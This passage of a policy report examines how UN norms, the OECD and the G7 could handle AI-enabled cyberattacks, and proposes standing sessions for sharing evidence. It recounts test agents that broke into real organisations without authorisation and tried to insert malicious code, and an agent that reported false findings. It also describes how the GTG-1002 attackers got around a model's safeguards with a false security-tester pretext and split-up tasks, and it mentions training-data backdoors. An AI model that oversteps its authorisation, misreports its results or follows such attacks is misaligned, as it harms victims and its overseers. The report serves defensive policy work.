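At seven, C's cybersecurity agency finds traces of the model in the hospital's logs and contacts B through the UN directory, giving the times of the attack and the relevant internet addresses. B now has notice, so it should acknowledge the message, contact the company and check whether the claim is plausible. If it is, B should get the company to suspend the account and keep the records. It should also tell C anything that could help stop the attack, as far as its law allows. B does not have to accept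 that A was responsible, and it may never find out who opened the account. If the company acts promptly but the attackers switch to another model, B has still met the norm, because states are expected only to take reasonable steps.

The case is harder if C sends no notice, but B's government has seen reports for months that attackers are using this company's model and has never asked the company about them. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British ships about mines in its waters. The judges inferred from the circumstances that Albania must have known about the mines, but held that its control over its territory was not enough to prove this. Many international lawyers think a state should act on what it ought to have known, but states have not agreed on this for cyberspace. A government that required its AI companies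 to report serious misuse would learn about attacks sooner, but would also find it harder to plead ignorance, which gives some governments a reason not to ask for such reports.

The response to the GTG-1002 campaign depended heavily on Anthropic, which detected the activity, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It also attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. A private company thus investigated and made the accusation, tasks that the norms assume governments will perform.

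If the model is open-weight, B loses most of its options. The unit in A downloads the weights once and runs the model on its own machines, so nothing passes through B during the attack, and the company has no account to suspend or log to share. If A instead rents servers in state D to run the model, C should notify D rather than B, because the hosting company in D can disconnect the servers.

B's experts could still help C by studying the model and describing what its attacks typically look like. Norm (i) might also apply, since it encourages states to prevent the spread of malicious tools. But a general-purpose model that also writes letters and fixes software is not obviously such a tool, and the UN experts in 2015 did not have one in mind. Any real responsibility would have to apply before release, as a duty to test what the model can do, and no UN norm requires such tests.

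### Why new norms are hard to agree

The example suggests a possible new norm that states should make sure AI companies on their territory act within a day of receiving credible notice that someone is using their models against critical infrastructure. This proposal is hypothetical but specific enough to test the usual objections.

Attribution is often slow, and governments choose when to publish it. The United States and its allies took seven months to blame North Korea publicly for WannaCry. AI may remove some of the clues that investigators use, such as the hours when attackers work and the mistakes typical of speakers of their native language. However, the FBI needed only days in the Binance case, and the proposed norm does not require attribution to a state. A company can suspend an account used to attack a hospital without knowing who is behind it. Attribution is essential only for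 sanctions or other penalties.

G7 governments also carry out cyber operations. Britain has a National Cyber Force, Canadian law permits operations against foreign networks, and Japan passed a law in 2025 that lets the authorities disable attackers' servers. These governments are very unlikely to agree to a ban on using AI in hacking, and other states would notice the hypocrisy if they proposed one for others only. A norm that protects hospitals is easier for them to accept, since a state can have a cyber force and still leave hospitals alone. The proposed norm could still cause them trouble, because a government might not want its companies to give a foreign state the records of an account that turned out to belong to that government's own intelligence service.

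Russia, China and North Korea, the states the G7 accuses most often, are not members. A G7 promise not to attack hospitals would therefore bind the countries least suspected of doing so. The three states do take part at the UN. Digital Watch lists China and Cuba among the speakers at a session marking ten years of the eleven norms, which Russia and China helped to write. Their participation has not ended the accusations, so including these states in an agreement does not guarantee that they will follow it. The proposed norm depends less on their cooperation because it is addressed to the countries where AI companies operate. If the G7 countries applied it, attackers would lose access to many of the best closed models, regardless of what their own governments had signed. They could still use open-weight models or models from companies elsewhere.

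Some governments and lawyers object that existing international law already covers AI-enabled attacks and that new texts might weaken it by implying a gap. Russia has long called for a new treaty, which Western governments mostly oppose. The G7 members disagree, however, on what existing law requires. France, Germany, Italy and Japan hold that a state has a legal duty, known as due diligence, to act against harmful cyber operations from its territory. Britain and the United States have not accepted that such a binding rule exists in cyberspace, and treat norm (c) as voluntary. Existing law is therefore not much help to a hospital whose attackers use an American model.

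The G7 could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing how its members will apply norms (c) and (h) to AI companies, without deciding whether the duty is legal or political. The Ise-Shima Cyber Group could use the Dinard format, in which each government describes its practice, but this time require answers to specific questions, such as who receives a notice at night and whether the government can order a company to suspend an account. This would probably help more than another declaration that international law applies.

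### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have already tried a similar approach with commercial hacking tools. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process to deal with companies that sell spyware and other means of breaking into devices. Governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society groups take part. In April 2025 more than twenty governments supported its voluntary code of practice for states.

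The code covers responsible use of the tools, which many of the participating governments buy for their police and intelligence services. The organisers did not try to ban them. Governments promise, among other things, to keep their own use lawful and under oversight, to control exports and to consider a supplier's conduct when they buy. The code therefore deals fairly directly with the problem that G7 states run offensive operations themselves. It can also work to some extent without Russia or China, because the sellers want customers and staff in the participating countries.

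The code is not binding, and a seller can move to a country that has not joined. Israel, home to several of the best-known spyware companies, was not among the initial supporters. There is little public evidence that the code has reduced abuse, partly because governments keep their purchases secret.

The approach would transfer only partly to AI. A spyware company may have a few dozen government customers and can investigate each one, while an AI company may have hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them harmless. A code on AI would have to focus on the few accounts that attempt intrusions and on the resellers who, according to the NCSC, supply attackers with model access. Governments could promise to act against illegal resellers on their territory and to answer each other's notices quickly. Open-weight models involve no continuing sale to control, so a code could only influence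 the developer's decision to release the model and the companies that rent out computers to run it.

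## The OECD: recommendations, incident records and company reports

The OECD has worked on cybersecurity since 1992 and has had AI principles since 2019. Separate groups of officials do most of the work on the two subjects. The OECD also publishes two collections relevant to AI-enabled attacks: a database of AI incidents that software compiles from the news, and AI companies' answers to a questionnaire on the G7's code of conduct. Neither is a channel for confidential evidence about attacks.

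### The digital security strand

Officials from member countries discuss cybersecurity in the OECD's Working Party on Digital Security. According to the OECD, the group concentrates on risks to economic and social activities and on the security of digital products and services. Bernat and Crean, of the OECD's science and technology directorate, explain that Interpol, the Council of Europe and a UN office deal with cybercrime, other UN groups deal with the conduct of states, and standards bodies write the technical rules. After an attack on a hospital, the working party could discuss why hospitals spend too little on backups, but other organisations would have to find the attacker.

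In 2022 the OECD Council adopted a recommendation on digital security risk management with nine principles. Four of them, on awareness, responsibility, human rights and cooperation, apply to everyone. The other five are for the leaders of governments, companies and other organisations, who should keep reassessing their risks, take their suppliers into account and test their plans for continuing to work after an attack. AI appears in the text only in a list of subjects covered by other OECD standards. The principles still suit the attacks of late 2026 fairly well, since the NCSC found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. But they are too general for a company to learn from them how quickly it should install a fix.

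The Council also instructed the working party to serve as a forum for exchanging information "to identify good practice". Under that mandate, officials could compare how their countries get companies to update old software. It is less clear whether they could exchange traces of an ongoing intrusion. The working party must report to the Council on the recommendation by 2027, and governments could then ask whether the principles need anything specific on AI agents.

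A second recommendation from 2022 covers the treatment of vulnerabilities, where the problem is partly legal. An earlier OECD working paper, *Encouraging vulnerability treatment*, found that technical experts had developed good practice for reporting and fixing flaws, but that the law in some countries did not sufficiently protect "ethical hackers" from legal proceedings. A researcher who risks a lawsuit may not report a flaw.

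The OECD's *Good Practice Guidance on the Co-ordination of Digital Security Vulnerabilities* (2022) explains to policymakers how the reporting works in practice. Coordination matters most when many products share a flaw. If a researcher finds a flaw in a component that 200 products use, the first maker to release a fix may reveal it to anyone who wants to attack the other 199. A coordinator, often a national cybersecurity agency, contacts the makers and gets them to agree on a release date.

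Both texts predate AI agents that can search for flaws on their own. A coordinator who used to handle a few such cases a month may now receive dozens, some of them duplicates from people using the same model. Governments may also have to decide whether legal protection for researchers covers those whose agents probed more systems than they intended. The OECD would be a sensible place to settle these questions because they concern law and incentives and require no secret information.

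### The AI strand

The OECD adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principle on robustness, security and safety, AI systems should work properly even when someone misuses them in a foreseeable way, and should not create unreasonable safety or security risks. In 2024 the members added that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm. These are expectations of the people who build and run AI systems, and a criminal running a downloaded model has no reason to follow them.

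The Working Party on AI Governance oversees this work with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of more than 40 countries that partnered with the OECD in 2024. Companies, trade unions and civil society groups also comment on drafts. The expert group on AI incidents, for instance, included people from IBM and Microsoft.

Both strands come under the Digital Policy Committee, but they seem to have limited contact. The acknowledgements in the expert group's main paper list about 45 contributors, none identified as working for a national cybersecurity agency, though some are listed only by country. At a panel in February 2026, Maria Paz Canales of the advocacy group Global Partners Digital described a similar separation across the field, saying that AI incidents and cybersecurity incidents go into disconnected reporting systems although the risks overlap, according to Digital Watch's *AI Meets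 Cybersecurity Trust Governance & Global Security* (2026).

The OECD has published little on attackers' use of AI agents. There appears to be no formal OECD paper on the subject from 2025 or 2026, and no public record of a meeting devoted to it. The OECD says a work plan of the Global Partnership on AI includes further analysis of "agentic AI" among many other projects.

The closest text is *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 article on an OECD website that gives its authors' own views. It is mainly about attacks on AI systems and mentions only briefly that frontier AI may speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The article calls for research on hidden instructions that work against several models, on securing AI agents, and on poisoned training data. It cites a 2025 finding by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute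 that as few as 250 malicious documents could be enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes.

The article also proposes that the G7 and the OECD build better channels for sharing information on vulnerabilities, because flaws in AI often do not fit existing disclosure procedures. An ordinary software flaw can be traced to a maker and a version number and usually has a patch, but a hidden instruction that works against five companies' models has no single maker, and each company may be able to block only some variants of it. The article expressed the hope that work on such channels would begin under the French G7 presidency, but the G7's public texts from 2026 do not set one up.

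### The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor

The monitor depends on two definitions that the OECD published in 2024. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out both. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The four kinds of harm are injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

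An agent encrypting a hospital's files would be an incident, while an agent scanning the hospital's network and finding no way in would be a hazard. The definitions are broad enough to cover most AI-enabled attacks, but they fit capability theft less well. If a person copies a model's weights without using AI, the developer is harmed, but no AI system has caused that harm.

The monitor collects articles from reputable news outlets, which the OECD selected by website traffic. AI then summarises each event, labels it and explains the label. No victim or investigator has to submit anything, so the monitor can cover many countries at low cost, but it misses any attack that journalists don't hear about. MUFG (2026), a bank, cited figures from the monitor showing that incidents rose from about 50 a month in 2020 to nearly 500 in early 2026. These figures cover every kind of AI incident, including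 fraud and biased decisions, and the rise partly reflects increased press coverage of AI.

The OECD classifies the monitor's entry on Google's findings about AI agents in theft and extortion as an incident. The entry shows how much a defender can learn from the monitor.

| Subject | What the entry contains | What a defender would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Theft of credentials, compromised software suppliers, extortion | The products attacked and the way in |
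| AI system | "Autonomous AI agents" with the task of "goal-driven organisation" | The model and the attack software |
| Victims | Businesses, in the industry "digital security" | Their sectors and countries |
| Time | 2025 to 2026 | Dates that the defender could compare with logs |
| Human role | "Minimal human involvement" | The steps that people still carried out |
| Harm | Economic or property damage, theft of proprietary AI data | The amount and type of data, and the cost |

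A security chief could learn from this entry that attackers now use agents to steal passwords quickly, and that shortening the time a stolen password works would be worthwhile. The entry also credits the findings to Google's threat researchers, whose own publications are a much better source of technical detail. But a security team couldn't use the entry to search a network for intruders, as it could with the FBI's December announcement.

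The entry also summarises a two-year trend, which may include hundreds of separate intrusions, rather than one incident. The OECD's *AI Models Enable Unprecedented Cyberattacks, Raising Global Security Concerns* (2026) similarly combines Anthropic's Mythos, other Claude models and models from OpenAI in a single record. It mentions the hacking of more than 600 devices and the theft of government data, but a reader cannot tell which model the attackers used in each attack.

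The labels are also inconsistent. The OECD entry *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Outpace Traditional Defenses, Escalating Global Security Risks* groups five Taiwanese articles from December 2025. The software classified two as hazards, one as an incident and two as "complementary information", while the entry as a whole counts as a hazard. To justify the incident label, the software cited a harm category "(e)", although the published definition stops at (d). One of the five articles is about a Stanford experiment that tested an AI system against human hackers, and another is about a phishing theft in which the attackers did not use AI as a weapon.

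In *AI Agents Secretly Collude and Attack Systems, Prompting Global Cybersecurity Warnings*, the OECD's software combined a case in which OpenAI's test agents cheated and broke into systems with a warning from over 100 technology companies about attacks. An agent that misbehaves in a test calls for a different response than a criminal who directs an agent.

Researchers can use the monitor to find press coverage and see which subjects are attracting attention. It is, however, a much weaker measure of AI-enabled attacks than Japan's breach reports, which are provisional but come from the companies affected.

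### The common reporting framework

To address the dependence on news, the OECD has developed a standard form for describing incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal compared four existing systems, including the monitor and an OECD portal on product recalls, and found 88 criteria for describing an incident, an AI system or a faulty product. They kept 29, ten of which appeared in at least three of the four systems, while the other 19 filled gaps. The Global Partnership on AI approved the resulting framework in December 2024, and the OECD published it in early 2025.

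Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- the AI system's connection to the incident, such as direct cause or intentional misuse
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity, from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

Optional fields include the date, the country, the name of the AI system, the critical infrastructure affected, the steps taken in response and the system's level of autonomy. The autonomy field would be especially useful for attacks by AI agents. It has four main levels, from a system that only supports a human to one that acts with no human in the loop. The G7's SBOM for AI has no field for autonomy.

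Suppose a hospital and an AI company each report the same attack. The hospital knows when its files became unreadable and how many operations it cancelled, but not which model the attackers used. The company knows the model, the account and the commands, but may have only an internet address for the victim. Each can complete all seven mandatory fields. If both leave out the date and the country, people may not notice that the reports describe the same attack, and the 29 criteria do not include a shared case number. The form also has no dedicated field for technical traces, although either party could attach them as supporting material.

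Perset and colleagues wrote mainly for policymakers who want to know which AI systems cause harm and where. Their framework allows other reporting systems to make more fields mandatory. A version for cyberattacks could require the date, the country and the level of autonomy, and add a case number. Most of the work would be deciding who may read the reports, since the framework does not override privacy, intellectual property or security laws.

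The framework is non-binding, according to the OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents*, and national authorities can test it without changing their laws. The clearest sign of official interest is the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 on reporting serious incidents under the EU's AI Act. The Commission wanted to align the guidance with the OECD's monitor and framework, which stops short of adopting the 29 criteria. The OECD also planned to let companies, officials and members of the public submit reports directly to the monitor, according to its *From deepfake scams to biased AI*. Open submissions would bring in cases that journalists miss, but a company is unlikely to describe an embarrassing break-in on a public website unless a law requires it.

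### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

In October 2023 the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. Four of the code's 11 actions bear directly on attacks or theft. The first is to look for risks before and after release, including a model's ability to help find and exploit software flaws. The second concerns misuse after release. The fourth is to share information about incidents with other developers and with governments. The sixth covers security, including insider threats and the protection of model weights.

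The G7 then asked the OECD to find a way of monitoring whether developers follow the code. In February 2025, the OECD produced a questionnaire built around the 11 actions, as its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes. In the first version, the OECD asked companies how they limit access to unreleased model weights, whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats, how often they review their security, and how they share information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse.

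These questions all concern practices. The OECD did not ask how many accounts a company had closed for attempted break-ins, how many victims it had warned or whether anyone had tried to steal its model weights. A company could therefore answer every question in full without disclosing any attack.

Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) made it simpler for small companies, separated the questions for model developers from those for companies that build on or use models, and took account of AI agents. By then, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it.

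Akinai counted 19 organisations that had answered by April 2025 and 31 whose answers under version 2.0 appeared on 2 October 2026. Four more followed in November, according to the OECD's list. The second version is open to a much wider range of organisations, so the increase does not necessarily show progress. The 31 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere, as well as the Paris public transport operator RATP and a South Korean preparatory school. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, had pledged to report but was not on the list.

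No Chinese organisation was on it either, though the best open-weight models are Chinese and the NCSC found that some attackers use cheap open models. The questionnaire therefore covers several of the companies that can watch for misuse on their own servers but omits many whose models attackers can run unobserved.

The OECD publishes the answers in full but does not check whether they are true. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* says that staff verify only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. They may also ask for further information that is not for publication. An organisation can lose its listing if its answers prove inaccurate or if it acts contrary to them, but someone other than the staff would probably have to discover the problem.

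### What two developers answered

OpenAI and Anthropic both completed the first version in April 2025 and reported again in October 2026. Their first answers differ greatly in length.

OpenAI wrote in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) that it gives access to unreleased weights only to people whose roles require it. It has a dedicated insider threat team, uses cryptographic protections and real-time monitoring, and commissions an independent security audit at least once a year. It combines automated detection with human investigators to counter misuse. It publishes some of its findings on malicious users and passes others to competitors, industry groups and "relevant authorities".

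These answers show that OpenAI has the programmes a reader would hope for, but not how well they work. The company did not disclose how many people can access the weights, what the auditors found, or which authorities are told about an attack and how quickly, so a company with much weaker security could have given nearly the same answers.

Anthropic (2025) answered the five-part question on security, including the protection of weights, with one sentence referring readers to sections of its website. It dealt with most of the other questions in the same way. A company can rewrite its website at any time, so a reader who follows the link a year later may not see what Anthropic was reporting in 2025, though the website may well contain more than a form would. Relying on links also makes Anthropic's answers slow to compare with OpenAI's. The answers contain few specific facts. One is that Anthropic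 had signed an agreement to share information on threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic's public account of the GTG-1002 campaign, published seven months later, was far more useful to defenders than either questionnaire, and it had no connection to the OECD. But a detailed description of how the companies guard their model weights would also help thieves, and the OECD forbids the companies to include confidential or sensitive information.

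Brookings, an American think tank, reviewed the framework in January 2026 and found that the freedom it gives companies makes their reports harder to compare. It also thought the purpose and intended readers were still unclear. The OECD analysed the first reports, from 20 organisations, in 2025 and plans a further analysis of those it received by 1 September 2026. That analysis could be more useful on cyber misuse if the staff asked for non-public information, as they are entitled to, and then published totals, which would not expose any one company's defences. One such total is the number of governments that developers had alerted.

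### Two precedents for sensitive work

The OECD has dealt with security services before. On 14 December 2022, in Gran Canaria, ministers and other senior representatives of its members and the EU adopted the *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities*. It was the first intergovernmental agreement on common safeguards for such access in national security and law enforcement. Governments wanted it because doubts about surveillance were threatening the flow of data between countries, especially from Europe to the United States.

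National security and law enforcement officials took part in drafting with data protection experts. They agreed on seven principles, including a legal basis for access, prior approval, independent oversight and redress for people whose rights a government has violated. So the OECD can get security officials to negotiate a public text on a subject they normally avoid discussing.

The participants made this easier by describing safeguards their countries already shared. They compared laws and procedures and did not have to disclose any operations. The declaration is also not legally binding. A similar text on AI-enabled attacks could set out when a government may ask an AI company for an attacker's logs and what it may pass to another country. That would remove one obstacle to sharing evidence, but governments would have to share the evidence itself elsewhere.

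The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the standards against money laundering, is a different model. The G7 created it at the Paris summit of 1989, and it wrote its first 40 recommendations within a year. The OECD houses its secretariat, but the task force is a separate organisation with its own members, including China. Experts from other countries examine whether each member has put the standards into law and whether the law works in practice, and the task force publishes the results.

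It can also put a country with serious failings on a public list. Banks elsewhere tend to check that country's transactions more closely, which makes trade and investment more expensive, so governments try hard to get off the list. A list of countries with poor defences against AI-enabled attacks would not have a similar effect, because companies cannot easily refuse internet traffic from a whole country. Attackers might even use it to choose targets. Pressure through banks also has limits. North Korea has been on the task force's most severe list for more than a decade, and the FBI still blamed its hackers for the thefts from Bybit and Binance.

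National financial intelligence units exchange evidence on individual suspects through the Egmont Group, a network separate from the task force, under their own confidentiality rules. The task force does not normally exchange such evidence itself, so neither precedent shows that the OECD could host an exchange of live evidence about attacks.

Peer review would suit a narrower task. If governments agreed that each should be able to reach the AI companies on its territory at any hour, reviewers from two other countries could send an unannounced test message and time the reply. The test would take a day, compared with more than a year for a full evaluation by the task force, and governments could repeat it whenever the contact points or the leading companies changed.

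## The case for standing sessions on AI agents used in attacks

A standing session is a meeting on one subject that recurs on a fixed schedule with the same participants, whoever holds the presidency. Neither the G7 nor the OECD appears to hold one on AI agents used in cyberattacks, and no government seems to have publicly proposed one, so the case for one rests on past incidents, especially GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025.

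### The nearest proposals

Canada has suggested a permanent body, but one that would evaluate AI models before their release. Evan Solomon raised the idea of this "technology stability board" with his G7 counterparts in September 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg. A week earlier, Prime Minister Mark Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board would make sense. Such a board might discover that a new model can break into banks, but it would not collect evidence from a bank after a break-in. The high-level group that the digital ministers considered in October could deal with an attack, but also with every other sudden development in frontier AI.

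At a closed lunch with G7 leaders in Evian, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Nothing binding came of it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. The lunch was only the second formal summit session in which G7 leaders had met company representatives, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011, according to Kirton (2026) in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*. The companies that hold much of the evidence about AI agents used in attacks have no regular seat at the G7.

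Academics have also asked the G7 to act. *Coordinating control* (Chan, Alden and Bjola, 2026), an essay in a book for the Evian summit, warned that agents could run an entire attack campaign without skilled operators. It called for shared standards, accountability and cross-border oversight, a much wider agenda than exchanging evidence about attacks.

The most detailed proposal comes from Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want industry and governments to set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, a global institution that would gather signs of hostile agents from model developers, cloud platforms and similar companies, analyse them and coordinate the response. The exchange would handle data continuously, whereas a standing session would bring officials together a few times a year. The two could complement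 each other, because the exchange needs governments to agree on rules. However, nobody seems to have suggested that the G7 or the OECD should host either.

### How GTG-1002 worked

The attackers chose about thirty targets in several countries, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They then built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that could run several intrusions at the same time. To get past the model's training against harmful behaviour, they pretended to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent individually.

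Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which an AI agent surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in.

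The agent was fast but unreliable. It sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers mostly used freely available security tools, and the software they built themselves mainly connected those tools to the model.

### Who knew what

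| Period | Anthropic | The targets | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-September 2025 | Had records of the activity but had not recognised an attack | No public sign that any had noticed | No public sign that any had noticed |
| Mid-September | Detected suspicious activity and began to investigate | As before | As before |
| The next ten days | Mapped the campaign and banned accounts as it found them | Anthropic notified affected organisations "as appropriate" | Anthropic passed information to authorities |
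| Late September to 12 November | Knew the part of the campaign that ran on Claude | Those it had notified could search their own networks | Some authorities had Anthropic's information |
| 13 November | Published its findings | Any organisation could read the account | Every government could read the account |

Anthropic has not publicly named the authorities or the targets. It is also unclear whether the company told every targeted organisation or only those the attackers breached. One G7 government may have known everything by the end of September, while another may have learned of the campaign from the press.

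Anthropic could see only how the attackers used Claude, so it did not know whether they were also using other companies' models. It found signs that the attackers had handed their access to the victims' systems to other teams after the first intrusions. Banning the attackers' Claude accounts would not have removed those teams, and only the victims could find out whether they were still inside.

### What a session could have changed

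About eight weeks passed between detection and publication. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group had planned a meeting for that autumn, so the right officials were already in touch. If the group had also held a standing session with agreed rules, Anthropic or the first agency it contacted could have warned all seven governments and the EU in September. Each agency could then have asked the likely targets in its country to check their records.

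Other AI developers could have searched for the same behaviour. Once they knew what to look for, they might have noticed an account that claimed to belong to a security firm, ran many small tests against a chemical company and sent several requests per second.

The published account might also have been easier to use. Anthropic explained the attackers' method at length but listed no internet addresses or file names that a security team could search for in its logs. It also corrected the account the day after publication. The first version gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second, when Anthropic had meant thousands of requests in total, often several per second. A defender who had set an alarm to the first figure would have missed the attack. Officials from several agencies might have caught the mistake if they had read a draft together.

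A session might have helped only in the eight weeks, and the benefit would have been small if Anthropic or the American authorities had already warned everyone who needed to know. It could not have prevented the first intrusions, because nobody outside the attackers' group seems to have known about them, and detection depended on Anthropic's monitoring of its own service. Nor could it have stopped the attackers from opening new accounts or moving to a different model.

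### Does any one party have enough evidence?

The argument for standing sessions depends on three claims: no single party has enough evidence about AI agents used in attacks, existing meetings do not stay on the subject long enough for the parties to pool their evidence, and regular meetings would produce something that written guidance does not.

The claim about evidence is well supported. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers to spread their work over more models and platforms, so that no single observer can recognise the whole attack. They cite a break-in at Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026. The attackers combined Claude with OpenAI's models, so each developer would have seen at most half of the conversation.

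During security tests in 2026, Claude models entered the systems of three organisations without permission, and two of the three had not noticed, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic had records of the break-ins but did not recognise them until it reviewed those records. A developer may therefore have the only useful evidence without knowing it, and a warning from elsewhere can give it a reason to look.

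### Do the existing meetings lose the subject?

This claim is weaker, since the Cybersecurity Working Group's work on the SBOM for AI survived two changes of presidency.

But the group's publications have covered only the parts of the subject that need no evidence from victims. A fixed session would make it harder to avoid the rest, because members could not fill the time with another subject.

The G7 has a small precedent for this. In March 2024 its industry and digital ministers created a group of contact points to exchange information on semiconductors (*G7 Ministerial Declaration*, 2024). In May 2026, two presidencies later, the digital ministers welcomed the continuation of its work, according to the text kept by the G7 Research Group. A narrow group can evidently continue without much attention from leaders. It is harder to tell whether members have learned anything new from it, since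 it appears to publish little.

### What would a session produce?

Shared indicators of agent activity are the most useful thing the sessions could produce, and the hardest to make. An indicator is a trace that suggests an attack, such as a known hostile internet address. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect indicators for agents to go out of date quickly, because an agent can rewrite its code and vary its behaviour from one target to the next. Patterns of behaviour may last longer, such as a login followed within seconds by tests of the same password on forty other systems, or an intruder keeping precise notes on every machine.

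Because the indicators expire, regular meetings have an advantage over a guidance document, which may be out of date within months. But if useful indicators last only weeks, quarterly meetings are also too slow, and participants would have to exchange indicators between meetings.

Even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' chances, according to research that Mittelsteadt and colleagues draw on. For example, if an intrusion takes five steps and a defender has a 10% chance of noticing each one, the attacker goes undetected 59% of the time. At 20% per step, that falls to 33%. This assumes the steps are independent, which favors the defender, since an agent that has learned to avoid one alarm may avoid the others too.

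A common description of incidents would be easier to agree on. Officials have trouble comparing even well-documented cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, as TechInformed noted, although Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as largely free of human intervention. Both statements can be true, because people still made a few decisions in each campaign. By April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion without human help, though only against small, weakly defended networks. A minister who hears "autonomous" in all three contexts needs to know what degree of autonomy each speaker means.

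Inconsistent names for actors cause similar confusion. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report covers 37 actors under the company's own labels, and another developer that found the same actors would label them differently. A session could keep a table of equivalent names and, for the rest, adapt the OECD's common reporting framework.

The simplest product of standing sessions would be a list of people at AI companies who can suspend an account and preserve its records at any hour. Governments could make such a list without a meeting, but someone needs to keep it current, because people change jobs and a number that nobody has called for a year may not work during an attack.

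### Objections

When attackers run open-weight models, no provider can report them. This is the most serious objection to a session built around AI companies, but it is weaker if the session also collects evidence from victims, because an agent leaves traces in the victim's network whichever model it uses.

Defenders can also gather evidence with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up only to attract intruders. Anyone who enters one is either an attacker or there by mistake. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want organisations that already run honeypots to start recording agent activity. If seven national agencies did so and compared their results, they could learn about agents built on open models without help from a developer. Careful attackers may recognise a decoy, though, so the results would overrepresent careless attackers.

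Ordinary security measures would have stopped nearly everything the NCSC saw in autumn 2026. AISI's *Incident Report*, on a test that went wrong in July, also names standard precautions as the most effective response. If a government has to choose between a new meeting and helping hospitals update their software, it should help the hospitals. But a session costs little and could make that help more precise. For example, if the members' cases showed that agents mostly got in through old remote-access software, the agencies could tell organisations to replace it first.

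A quarterly session could decide in advance who calls whom during an attack and what they may say. Members may not have time to negotiate this once an attack starts, because an agent can find and exploit a weakness in an afternoon. The session itself would not help stop an attack in progress. The participants should be the people who investigate incidents, with diplomats joining only when the members want to accuse a state.

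It is fair to object that a standing session would duplicate existing work. ANSSI already lists the exchange of experience, threat analyses and good practice among the Cybersecurity Working Group's tasks, and developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum. The best response is to hold the session within the working group instead of creating another body. Even then, if the group already compares cases of AI-enabled attacks in private, the session would add little beyond a fixed schedule and the presence of companies. The group's members are also agency heads or people in equivalent roles, as its chairs explained in 2025, and people at that level rarely have time to go through logs.

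### Agents that exceeded their authorisation in tests

In GTG-1002, a state-sponsored group directed the agent. Several incidents in 2026 had no such attacker and began as security exercises that developers or government testers had given to agents. The agents went beyond what they were authorised to do and acted against real organisations.

Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026). In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered trace dates from 9 July, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks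 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and contained the problem within about an hour. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it. It notified GitHub, the platform involved, and contacted other affected parties.

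These figures are not directly comparable. AISI counted attempts in a single exercise with open internet access and found them in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in twelve. Anthropic counted actual break-ins across a very large collection of tests and found three in 141,006, or about one in 47,000. The difference between the two rates therefore does not measure how much more careful one tester was than the other.

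A victim may be unable to tell the two kinds of incident apart at first. The maintainer who received the malicious code could not know whether a criminal, an intelligence service or a government laboratory was behind it. This is a good reason for a single alert channel. If GitHub or a small software project had to decide which of two forums was responsible before reporting, it might report to neither.

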